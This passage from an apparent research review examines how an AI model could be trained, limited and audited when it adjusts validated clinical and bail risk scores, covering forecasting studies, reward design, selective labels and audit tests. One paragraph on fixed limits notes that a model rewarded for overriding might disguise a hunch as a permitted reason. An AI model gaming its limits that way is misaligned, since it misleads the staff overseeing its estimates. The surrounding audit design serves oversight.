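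These tasks could not show whether a model would leave a forecast unchanged when it should, because the designers chose them so that an accurate forecast always required the context. An assistant reading a triage file will usually find details that should not change the score.

Models also had trouble turning a correct explanation into a correct number. Ashok and colleagues asked them to explain how the context should affect a forecast before making it. Even the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and also cut the error by at least half in only 75% of tasks. An assistant could likewise give a sound reason for an override and still move the risk estimate by the wrong amount.

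In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The statistical forecast for the Spring Festival was 842 to 1,449 tickets a day, on an altered scale that hides the true volumes. The model looked up sales for the same holiday a year earlier, which were roughly 350 to 520 a day, and based a new forecast on them. The average percentage error during the holiday fell from 263% to 33%.

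Over a longer period of 126 days, the revised forecast had about the same average absolute error (186) as Prophet (183), a standard forecasting program that had been given the holiday dates. The published figures imply that the language model's revisions cut the error sharply on the 20 holiday dates and left it almost unchanged on the other 106 days. The original forecast was weaker than Prophet's on those ordinary days, and the revised forecast's average error there was still about 205, compared with about 153 for Prophet.

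*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini numerical context, such as weather data and sales promotions. The model judged whether each factor should raise or lower the forecast, then chose an adjustment. With records of past adjustments that had worked, it reduced squared error by 6% to 29% on seven datasets. Without those records, the same procedure increased squared error by 16% for electricity demand. With a simpler set of records, which kept the model's original adjustments whenever they had helped, squared error increased by 59% for shop sales.

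On two electricity-price datasets, entering extra numbers directly into the statistical model worked better than asking GPT-5 mini to interpret them. When the researchers shifted one of the inputs by 12 hours, the statistical model lost most of the benefit of the extra numbers, while GPT-5 mini gave less weight to the faulty input and produced the better forecast. A detail available as a reliable number probably belongs in the rule, but a language model may be more useful when someone has to notice that the number is unreliable.

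The events that helped most in these studies resemble the professor's broken leg. A holiday or maintenance period has a date, someone can confirm it, and it affects the outcome in an obvious way. The statistical forecast may have missed it because the data contained few similar events, but last year's holiday can still show roughly how large the effect will be.

A character description usually lacks these advantages. "Respectful and motivated" is one person's opinion, and it may repeat what a short criminal record already shows. Nobody can look up how defendants described as respectful behaved last year. In a bail file, the closest equivalent to a holiday would be a note that the defendant has an operation scheduled for the morning of the hearing. The forecasting results give some reason to trust a strong model to use that note, but little reason to trust its impression of the defendant's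 character.

### Completing the score

Sometimes the most valuable information in a file is an input that the score should have used. An assistant that finds such an input does not have to estimate a likelihood ratio, because the rule already assigns it points.

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) created 1,200 synthetic emergency cases for six medical calculators and left some of the necessary facts out of the notes. A language model marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary software then calculated every total possible given the unknown inputs, and asked a simulated doctor a question only if the answer could change the patient's category.

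Suppose a patient with chest pain has 2 points on the HEART score, but nobody has recorded his troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. His total could be anywhere from 2 to 4. A total of 3 is low risk and 4 is moderate, so the system asks for the result. If he had 0 points without troponin, his total could not exceed 2, and the system would not need to ask.

| Method | Correct category | Category too low | Questions per case |
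|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unmentioned facts as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 manage the whole task | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

When the simulated doctor answered perfectly, Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the system that asked only decisive questions, although 9.5% of Claude's questions could not have affected the result. When the doctor was sometimes wrong or unable to answer, Claude's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for that system. Under the same conditions, treating unmentioned facts as normal gave the right category in 88.0% of cases, but it still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these errors from the less dangerous ones that put patients in too high a category.

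Published case reports also lacked information, as the synthetic notes did. In 584 reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the patient's category only 52% of the time, and only 13% of the time for the HEART score. Published reports may omit facts that a hospital chart would include, so these percentages could differ in ordinary care.

Filling in a score's missing inputs may therefore help more than looking for reasons to override it. The gaps are common, a doctor or laboratory can often fill them, and each input already has a weight based on past outcomes, whereas the assistant may have to guess the likelihood ratio of a detail outside the score. However, the study only compared each category with the one a complete score would give. Its synthetic patients had no outcomes, so it can't show whether filling the gaps would make a score less well calibrated.

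Language models seem well suited to this narrower job. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested 11 models on synthetic patient descriptions. The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly but were only moderately good at assigning the final risk category. Every model's results improved substantially when ordinary software recalculated the score from the extracted facts.

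*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* shows how much a language model's role can affect the diagnosis of appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B missed 21 of 86 cases when it made the diagnosis itself. When it only extracted facts for a trained statistical model, the combined system missed 2. Three much stronger language models missed between 7 and 36 when they made the diagnosis themselves. At a second hospital, the combined system missed 15 of 230 cases, while the three stronger models missed 67 to 78. However, it also wrongly flagged 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, compared with 10 to 16 for the stronger models. Some of its advantage there may have come from a more cautious threshold.

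The order of the text also affected the language models' own diagnoses. When the researchers swapped the two halves of each description at the first hospital, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-pro fell from 75% to 52%, and the combined system's fell from 85% to 81%. The swap left the facts unchanged, so a change in the diagnosis could not have come from new information about the child.

The researchers had written these descriptions from tables of recorded facts, so they contained no additional information for a language model to find. With real notes, a system that extracts only the score's inputs would miss the equivalent of a broken leg, unless it also flagged important details that the score doesn't include.

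## How could an assistant be trained to override only when it is likely to be right?

An assistant could learn when to override a score by adjusting the score's estimate in many past cases and earning a reward when the adjustment improves the prediction. Researchers have tested several parts of this idea, mostly on news forecasts, maths problems and simulated bail decisions, but the complete design is still a proposal.

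| Part of the training | Status |
|---|---|
| Rewarding accurate probabilities once outcomes are known | Tested on world events and intensive-care notes |
| Discouraging unnecessary use of tools | Tested on maths problems |
| Learning when to show a person advice | Tested on members of the public judging bail cases |
| Adjusting a validated score, with no change as the default | Proposal, though forecasters have tested a similar formula |
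| Training on pairs of case files that differ in one detail | Proposal |

### An adjustment that starts at zero

In this design, the assistant doesn't state a risk of its own. It gives one number, d, which a program adds to the logarithm of the rule's odds:

new log-odds = log-odds from the rule + d

The assistant begins training with zero as its usual adjustment, which leaves the rule's estimate unchanged. Adding an adjustment d to the estimate's log-odds multiplies the odds by e^d, so d is the logarithm of the combined likelihood ratio of everything in the file that the score leaves out. A separate program compares the new risk with the decision threshold, so the assistant can't recommend more caution without claiming that the risk is higher.

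Once the outcome is known, the assistant earns:

reward = score of the revised probability − score of the rule's probability

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the assistant scores highest on average when it reports the probability it believes. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the assistant gave to what happened.

Suppose the rule gives a patient a 12% risk of needing intensive care and the assistant raises it to 35%. If the patient needs intensive care, the reward is ln(0.35/0.12), or +1.07. If not, it is ln(0.65/0.88), or −0.30. When a share q of such patients need intensive care, the average reward is 1.07q − 0.30(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 22%.

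| True rate in such cases | Average reward for saying 35% | Average reward for giving the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −0.14 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 25% | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 30% | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 35% | +0.18 | +0.18 |

At a true rate of 20%, the assistant is right that the risk is higher than the rule's estimate, but it loses because its own estimate is too high. It would lose more, 0.12 on average, by estimating 35% for the nurse's "gasping" note, where the true rate was only 13%.

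An override can earn a positive reward and still be a bad decision. If the true rate is 25%, an estimate of 35% earns more than keeping to the rule, but it also crosses a 30% threshold and sends patients to monitored beds they shouldn't have. Further training should correct this, because an estimate of 25% earns even more. A hospital could reward net benefit instead, but then estimates of 31% and 90% would earn the same, since both are above the threshold, and training would do little to teach the assistant the difference.

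The hospital could also penalize any nonzero adjustment by a small fixed amount, say 0.01. In this example, an adjustment would then be worthwhile only if the true rate was at least about 17%. The penalty makes the score slightly improper because the assistant would no longer report small but real differences, though most of those would not change a decision.

### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely, can use scores like these. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score to train the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events in the news. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date, and a separate model used later articles to establish what had happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179.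 Before training, it had done barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Its average calibration error fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applied the method to intensive-care records, using patients' earlier notes to make predictions and later notes to check them. The trained model did much better than the same model before this training and slightly better than GPT-5. But an assistant has to improve on a validated score, which may be harder than improving on another language model.

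The forecasting studies show how hard it can be to beat a good starting estimate. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and forecast events listed on Polymarket, a site where people bet on the future. They compared the model's logarithmic score with the betting crowd's, using the same calculation as the proposed reward. Training cut the model's average shortfall from 0.73 to 0.40, and every other model they tested also did worse than the crowd. However, these models made their own forecasts rather than trying to adjust the crowd's.

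*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four forecasting systems with a baseline that used the market price where one existed and a historical base rate otherwise. All four systems could see the market prices, but only Murphy's own was significantly better than the baseline overall. Foresight-32B, from the company where Turtel and colleagues work, did slightly worse than the baseline, although the difference could be due to chance.

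Averaging a forecast with a less accurate one can still improve it, if the less accurate one gets a small enough weight. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), market prices were more accurate than a language model on one set of questions, but a weighted average that gave the model about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. This is a reason to train an assistant to adjust the score by the right amount, instead of choosing between the score and its own estimate.

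Ye and colleagues also tested what their model had learned. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. The trained version also found slightly better articles, which lowered various readers' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. But the trained version also scored 0.035 lower without any articles, which suggests that its initial estimates had improved. An assistant that starts from a validated score already has a good initial estimate, so it might gain less from this kind of training.

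Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to the same case and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Because the rule's score is the same for every answer in the group, subtracting it from each answer's score doesn't change what the assistant learns. The assistant's tendency to leave the rule's output unchanged would have to come from its behavior before this training and from the penalty for adjustments.

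The standard version of GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread within the group, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can change the probability a model learns to report. Suppose the true risk is 12%, and half of the sampled answers are 10% and half are 14%. Their rewards differ widely when the patient needs intensive care but are nearly equal when he doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives too much weight to patients who turned out to be fine. By the paper's formula for large groups, training would pull the estimate toward about 2%. In their experiments, the division made the model's probabilities too extreme but left its accuracy about the same, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

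Rare details are also hard to learn from individual outcomes. If the assistant raises the risk from 12% to 35% and the true rate is 30%, its reward averages 0.11 but is either +1.07 or −0.30 in any one case. Distinguishing that average from zero would take roughly 130 cases. If the detail appears in 1% of files, finding that many cases would require about 13,000 patients with similar scores.

One way to reduce this noise is to learn from groups of similar patients. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained clinical language models with an extra term that pulled each patient's predicted risk toward the outcome rate among patients with similar notes. For one model, the full method cut the Brier score for predicting death within 30 days from 0.064 to 0.038, and the AUC rose slightly. But the same approach could worsen the prediction in a broken-leg case, where a patient's notes resemble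 those of 50 others except for one decisive fact, because it would pull his risk toward theirs.

### When only the right answer earns a reward

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a simpler reward, 1 point for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, trains a model for accuracy and not for honest probabilities, and predicts that the model will be overconfident. For example, if a patient has a 30% risk of needing intensive care, predicting that he won't need it is right 70% of the time. The assistant would learn to give that answer for every such patient, even if a 30% risk is high enough to justify a monitored bed.

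Rewarding only correct answers can also lead a model to use tools too much. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve maths problems with the option of running Python code. When the reward depended only on the final answer, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 tool calls per problem to 6.8. Because the reward didn't penalise tool calls, the model gained from any call that made a correct answer even slightly more likely.

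The researchers then changed the reward so that each tool call took 0.05 points off the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer with no calls still earned 1 point, and a wrong answer still lost 1. If a model has an 80% chance of being right without the tool, one call is worth making only if it raises that chance above about 82%.

| Model | Tool calls per problem, correct answers only | Tool calls per problem, balanced reward | Change in average accuracy |
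|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.1 | 1.7 | −1.1 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 2.8 | 1.1 | +0.9 points |

These averages don't show a drop in the smaller model's accuracy, from 40.0% to 35.8%, on one of the two sets of competition problems. It may have given up some useful calls there. On easy problems, its accuracy stayed at 92% while its tool use fell from 2.2 calls to 0.3.

Zeng and colleagues studied unnecessary calls to a tool, which is a different mistake from wrongly rejecting a tool's answer. The closest parallel for an assistant is asking for checks that can't change the decision, as several models did in Chu and Huang's scenarios. A penalty for each phone call or extra test should reflect the staff time it takes. If the penalty is too high, the assistant may skip a pharmacy call that would have confirmed a patient's use of blood thinners.

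### Copying people who override

If a hospital or court trained the assistant to recommend an override whenever an experienced person would have made one, without using outcomes, the assistant would learn people's mistakes as well as their insights. If it copied the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, it could learn to treat a missing telephone number as a reason for detention. An assistant that copied probation staff in Ontario would learn that almost every override should raise the risk level.

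Training an assistant to copy only the better judges might not solve the problem, because the predictable part of their decisions did no better than the bail tool. A language model that read the whole report might learn more of what these judges noticed, but checking this would require data on outcomes.

Past overrides are still useful as a source of ideas. An assistant could collect the reasons that doctors or judges gave, and statisticians could test whether each reason predicts the outcome among people with the same score. If doctors often give a reason that doesn't, it would become an example of when to leave the score alone.

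### When nobody saw the outcome

Training on outcomes also has a problem if past decisions hid some of them. Suppose a court's tool gives each of 100 defendants a 12% risk of missing a hearing, and all their files contain the same worrying remark. Judges release 50 of them, and 5 miss a hearing. The other 50 made a worse impression in court, and 20 of them would have missed a hearing if released. The true rate is therefore 25%, but the court can observe only the 10% rate among the defendants who were released.

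*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined five ways of handling such defendants when training a model. The last column applies each method to the example, assuming all 100 people have the same recorded facts.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Record that they appeared | They would have appeared if released | 5% |
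| Record that they missed a hearing | The judge was right to expect this every time | 55% |
| Leave them out | They are like the people released | 10% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data include everything that affected the decision | 10% |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar people released | People with similar records behave similarly | 10% at most |

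None of the methods recovers the true rate of 25%. An assistant that learned only from the people released would conclude that the remark lowers the risk from 12% to 10%, when it actually doubles the risk.

Steging and Zbiegień tried these methods on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania, using three types of statistical model. Only 0.01% of people denied bail were recorded as failing to appear, since nearly all of them were in jail. The models' predictions depended more on the choice of labels than on the type of model. Giving extra weight to some released defendants made almost no difference compared with leaving out those detained. Accuracy on held-out cases can't show which method is best, because those cases have the same missing outcomes.

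Recording every detained defendant as a missed hearing also creates a feedback loop. The model learns to predict high risk for the kinds of people judges detained in the past. If judges follow it and detain more of them, those detentions will enter the next version's training data as further evidence that such people miss hearings.

Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the first two methods could provide lower and upper bounds. A cautious court could reward a type of adjustment only if it predicted better than the rule under both bounds. In the example, raising the risk from 12% to 35% helps if the true rate is above 22%, but the bounds are 5% and 55%, so the assistant would get no reward. This would block an adjustment that improves predictions. The court might be able to narrow the bounds by looking at similar defendants who happened to come before lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues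 did.

### Pairs of files that differ in one detail

Developers could train an assistant, as well as test it, by adding or removing one detail in a patient's file. Its adjustments with and without the detail should differ by the logarithm of the detail's likelihood ratio. The altered file doesn't describe a real patient with an outcome, so the correct difference has to come from data on many real patients with the same score.

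In the following invented examples, d is the assistant's adjustment to the log-odds.

| Detail added to the file | Effect on the odds among people with the same score | Correct change in d |
|---|---|---|
| A bleeding patient takes blood thinners | Multiplied by 1.8 | +0.6 |
| A nurse writes "gasping" when the score already includes breathing rate | Multiplied by 1.1 | +0.1 |
| A patient's daughter describes at length how frightened she is | None | 0 |
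| A defendant will be in custody on the day of the hearing, and guards will bring him | A missed hearing becomes almost impossible | Large and negative |

Training cases should include vivid details that predict nothing, which are as important as the decisive ones. If every added detail called for an adjustment, the assistant could learn to react to anything unusual.

Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that training on contrasting examples can teach restraint. They paired answers to the same maths problem, one with few tool calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the answer with fewer. One model with 32 billion parameters made 82.8% fewer tool calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The pairs proposed here involve a different task, because they contrast two versions of a case rather than two answers to the same problem.

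The assistant might also learn superficial features of the training examples instead of what predicts outcomes. If the decisive details always include a date and the irrelevant ones always describe feelings, it could do well in training by reacting to dates and ignoring feelings. It would then overlook a suicidal patient's statement that she feels calm because she has decided what to do. If the added detail always comes at the end of the file, the assistant may learn to treat last sentences differently.

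A better set of pairs would include some with nearly identical wording but different meanings. For example, an operation on the morning of a hearing should greatly raise the chance that a defendant will miss it, while the same operation a month earlier may not matter. The details should appear in different places and in the words staff use. The hospital should then test the assistant on kinds of detail it never saw in training, and on complete, unaltered files with known outcomes. Good results on new pairs but not on real files would suggest that the assistant had learned patterns specific to the pairs.

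### Learning when to advise

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a related approach called learning to defer, in which a system either makes a prediction automatically or passes the case to a human expert. Training such a system requires data on how well the expert does in different kinds of case. An assistant that advises on a score could similarly learn whether to leave the score alone, adjust it or ask the doctor to look more closely. *TimeSeek* (2026) lists a similar choice between deferring, predicting and searching for more information as future work.

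*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that learning to defer can't handle selective labels, because it needs true outcomes to judge the human's decisions. The method may also send the best expert more cases than they have time for. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) adds that the method assumes the human does not learn. A doctor who sees the assistant's advice every day may change how she decides, which would make the training data outdated.

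Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a program that decides when to show people an algorithm's estimate. They recruited 1,096 people online to estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their release. Each person first made an estimate alone. The program then used the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to decide whether to show the algorithm's estimate. It had learned from 6,250 earlier human estimates, each labelled by whether the person or the algorithm had been closer to the outcome.

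In 74.1% of cases, the program made the right choice about whether to give advice. Always giving advice would have been right in only 42.0% of cases, because the person's first estimate was often at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

| Method | Average quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.719 |
| People always shown advice after their own estimate | 0.770 |
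| People shown advice when the program chose | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.801 |
| People shown advice only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 |

The program made people more accurate, but they still scored slightly worse than the algorithm alone on this proper scoring rule. The method in the last row requires knowing the outcomes in advance, so it can't be used in practice and only shows the most that better timing could achieve.

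People also paid more attention to advice when they saw less of it. In cases where they had initially disagreed with the advice, they adopted it exactly 74% of the time when the program gave it selectively and 31% when they always received it. Better timing could explain part of this difference, but people also followed randomly timed advice more when they received it less often. They may therefore be more likely to ignore an assistant that has found a broken leg if it flags something in every file.

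The way Noti and Chen labelled their training data may have made the program too reluctant to give warnings. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, the algorithm says 30% and a person says 10%. There is a 70% chance that the defendant will keep to the terms of his release, and the person's estimate will then be closer to the outcome. A program trained on labels that record which estimate was closer would learn to withhold the algorithm's estimate, although that estimate has the better average Brier score (0.21 compared with 0.25). This may help explain why people with the learned program wrongly classified 51% of the defendants who violated their terms as low risk, compared with 42% when people always saw the algorithm's estimate. The proposed reward avoids this by counting how much an adjustment improves the score, instead of how often it comes closer to the outcome.

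The participants were not judges, and all the defendants in the data had been released. The experiment shows that a system can learn when advice is useful to a person, but not that it can learn when a validated score is wrong.

### Fixed limits

A hospital could also restrict overrides with rules that don't depend on training. The simplest is a cap on the size of the adjustment. If the assistant may multiply or divide the odds by no more than 3, it can raise a 12% risk to 29% and a 3.4% risk to about 10%. The cap limits how much even a badly mistaken reading can distort the estimate. But it prevents the assistant from fully using a decisive fact. The assistant would still have to give Meehl's professor with the broken leg a 75% chance of going to the cinema.

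Another option is to allow overrides only for listed reasons, such as blood thinners or a confirmed error in an input. Statisticians can test each reason in advance and supply its likelihood ratio. But no list will include every good reason, and an assistant rewarded for overriding might describe a hunch as one of the permitted reasons. At the European bank studied by Berg and colleagues, loan officers got round a ban on overrides by changing the inputs. Requiring the assistant to quote the relevant passage would make such workarounds harder to hide.

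A hospital might instead require the assistant to state a likelihood ratio for each detail. Murphy tested something close to this on 80 forecasting questions. Asking a model directly for the ratio produced inflated answers that often pointed in the wrong direction. It worked better to ask, in separate requests, how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, on a scale from 0 to 10. A formula then combined the ratings:

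final log-odds = initial log-odds + α × sum of the logarithms of the rating ratios

The factor α reduces the effect of the evidence, partly because several search results may repeat the same information. The best version used short summaries of the evidence and an α of 0.35. One set of search results could then multiply the odds by at most about 2.9.

| Method | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
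| Initial estimate only | 63.1 |
| Best version with rated evidence | 65.7 |
| Model updates the probability in its own way | 70.4 |

The ratings improved on the initial estimate, but the model did better when it could revise the probability freely. With the full text of the search results and no summary of earlier evidence, the best α was 0.05 or less, so the ratings were almost useless. Murphy chose each α using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the rated versions. Requiring a model to state ratios may still be useful because people can check them against data, but it is a poor way to make the model's estimates accurate.

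An assistant that learns when to hold back can use the whole file, but it needs thousands of outcomes to learn from and may fail when patients or practices change. Fixed limits on its adjustments work from the first day, and staff can check whether the assistant follows them. A hospital could start with a tight cap and relax it for a particular reason only after enough outcomes showed that larger adjustments for that reason would have improved predictions. Meanwhile, if the cap prevents the assistant from using a fact that seems decisive, the assistant could flag the fact for the doctor to confirm.

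## How can an assistant's overrides be audited?

Before a hospital relaxes its cap on overrides made for a particular reason, or forbids them, it has to know how those overrides have turned out. Most methods for finding this out also work for doctors and judges, but an assistant can also be checked by having it read the same file again with a single detail changed.

### What to record

An audit needs one entry for every case, including those where the assistant followed the rule. The table shows an invented entry for the man with melaena.

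| Entry | Example | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's inputs and output | 1 point, 3.4% risk | Separates overrides from corrected inputs |
| Assistant's estimate from those inputs alone | 3.4% | Gives a starting point for measuring what the file added |
| Assistant's estimate after reading the file | 10% | Shows the size of the adjustment |
| Detail cited, with its place in the file | Apixaban (a blood thinner), medication list, 3 March | Lets staff check the fact and rerun the case without it |
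| Kind of claim | Higher risk | Separates claims about risk from claims about costs or policy |
| Doctor's decision before and after the advice | Send home, then admit | Shows whose judgement changed the result |
| Outcome, and whether treatment could have changed it | Transfusion on day 2 | Tests the claim |

The hospital should also save the exact text the assistant read, the assistant's instructions and the model version. Software should store the entry before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can improve the reasons later.

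The doctor's first decision matters because people often disagree with a tool's recommendation before they see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 1,891 cases from the Dane County bail trial. When the judge had not received the tool's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them about 30% of the time. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. Asking for a first decision every time would slow doctors down, so a hospital could ask in a random sample of cases.

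Log categories that are too broad can hide good judgement. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied five advisers at Georgia State University who logged 5,269 meetings with students, choosing from a list of 20 kinds of help and adding 1,888 free-text comments. In one of their examples, based on a real case, an adviser found a schedule with classrooms close together for a student with a medical condition who couldn't walk far. If the log records "help with schedule" for every student, an auditor can't tell from that entry whether the adviser used private information. An assistant's log would have the same weakness if it recorded only "concern flagged".

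### The swap test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a test of human experts on the fact that a rule can't distinguish between patients with identical inputs. It has four steps:

1. Pair cases whose inputs to the rule are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Then count the mistakes again.
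4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find the share of repetitions with fewer mistakes than the expert made, counting ties as half.

If the share is very small, the expert probably knows something the inputs don't contain. Suppose an auditor applies the test to an assistant's recommendations for 20 pairs of bleeding patients.

| Number of pairs | What happened | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Both patients had the same recommendation or the same outcome | None |
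| 5 | The assistant recommended admission only for the patient who needed treatment | 2 more mistakes |
| 1 | The assistant recommended admission only for the patient who did not | 2 fewer mistakes |

Only the last six pairs are informative. If the assistant had been guessing, it would have had an even chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all six right would be 1/64, and the chance of getting exactly five right would be 6/64. The first figure plus half the second is 4/64, or about 6%, which is slightly above the 5% usually required.

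Emergency physicians produced the same five-to-one split in the 100 closest pairs of patients that Alur and colleagues examined. The split was 42 to 2 in 1,000 pairs and 66 to 4 in all 1,808. Chance would produce either of these last two splits less than once in 1,000 tries. But only 70 of the 1,808 pairs were informative, partly because physicians admitted most patients. An assistant that rarely overrides the rule would also produce few informative pairs. If it recommends admission for 5% of patients with a given score, and 12% of all patients with that score have the outcome, only about 2% of pairs would be informative even if its recommendations were random.

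A positive result shows that the assistant's recommendations contain information about the outcome that no formula limited to the same inputs could provide, but it doesn't show that the overrides improve decisions. A swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged and adds or removes one missed case and one false alarm together. The result therefore doesn't depend on how harmful each error is, so an assistant can pass the swap test but fail the break-even test.

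With a language model, the auditor must also find out where the information came from. The assistant may have found the blood thinners. It may instead have used an exact haemoglobin value that the score puts in a broad category, or repeated a worry the doctor wrote in the notes. If the test uses published records, the model may have seen the outcomes in training.

An auditor can rerun the model on the same cases with part of the file removed, which isn't possible with a doctor. If the model no longer passes the test without the doctor's assessment, it was probably repeating the doctor's judgment. The auditor should also test recommendations the model makes from the score's inputs alone. The model then has no information beyond those inputs, so a clear pass would suggest that the pairs don't match closely enough.

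The swap test assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. Schechtman and colleagues adapted it to advice that is meant to change outcomes, and proved that a positive result then has more than one explanation. The advisers may have chosen the right students to help, or the help may have affected everyone who received it. Good advice could also appear harmful if advisers gave it mostly to students who were already in trouble. The test therefore works best on recommendations that the assistant made but nobody saw.

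Close pairs are also hard to find when a rule has dozens of inputs. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) proposes a different test for complex data such as text. The test checks whether the text helps predict the average outcome after adjusting for recorded facts.

### How many overrides an audit needs

The break-even test compares the outcome rate among overridden cases with the decision threshold. When all outcomes are visible, the number of upward overrides needed is approximately:

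n = [1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.842 × √(r(1 − r))]² / (r − t)²

Here t is the threshold and r is the true outcome rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of approving overrides that only break even to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising overrides that do better. With a threshold of 30% and a true rate of 40%, the hospital needs 136 upward overrides. If the assistant makes them in 5% of cases, that requires 136/0.05, or 2,720 cases.

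| True outcome rate (threshold 30%) | Upward overrides needed | Total cases, if 5% are upward overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 534 | 10,680 |
| 40% | 136 | 2,720 |
| 50% | 35 | 700 |

An audit can quickly show that overrides are excellent, but it takes a long time to tell slightly useful ones from slightly harmful ones. At the pace of the three hospitals in the swap-test study, collecting 2,720 cases of gut bleeding would take three to four years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model by then.

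Downward overrides at low thresholds are also slow to check. Suppose a hospital discharges patients whose risk is below 5%, and the assistant recommends discharging some who score above that. If their true risk is 2%, it takes roughly 250 overrides to show that it is below 5%, because only a handful of those patients will have bad outcomes.

These figures apply only if the hospital analyzes the results once, at the end. A hospital that checks them every month and stops as soon as they look good will approve useless overrides more than 5% of the time, unless it uses a stricter standard for the early checks.

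### When the decision hides the outcome

In silent running, the assistant reads each file and software stores its recommendation, but the people deciding don't see it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Staff couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't influence how long patients stayed.

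Even when an assistant runs silently, human decisions still affect which outcomes can be observed. Suppose an assistant silently recommends detaining 200 defendants whom a bail tool rates as low risk. Judges release 150 of them, and 30 of those miss a hearing. The rate among those released is 20%, but nobody knows how many of the 50 detained defendants would have missed a hearing. The true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, so an auditor can't tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 30%.

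The method behind the comparison of bail judges at the same release rate can narrow that range if cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose the stricter judges handled half of the 200 defendants and released 60, of whom 9 (15%) missed a hearing. The more lenient judges released 90 of the other 100, and 21 (23%) missed one. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives a missed-hearing rate of about 26%, so detaining all of these defendants would do more harm than good at a 30% threshold. A reliable estimate needs far more than 200 such cases, since 200 cases spread over 62 judges would be about three each.

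Silent running can also raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that it complicates informed consent, because the system may have information that could affect a patient's care. If the assistant finds a dangerous drug interaction that everyone missed, staff would want to know. The hospital could decide in advance which findings it will reveal immediately, and record each disclosure. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of silent trials found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for running them in healthcare.

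Neither of these designs measures how people respond to an override. To measure that, a court or hospital can show the assistant's override in a random half of the cases where it makes one, and only the rule's output in the other half. For example, if an assistant recommends detaining 1,000 low-scoring defendants, judges would see that recommendation for 500 of them, chosen at random, and only the rule's output for the other 500.

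| Result | Override hidden (500 people) | Override shown (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed a hearing | 60 | 30 |
| Released and appeared | 340 | 270 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 100 | 200 |

Showing the override prevented 30 missed hearings. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so the 70 people missing from the "released and appeared" row must have been jailed when they would have appeared if released. The overrides were worthwhile only if a missed hearing is at least 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary detention.

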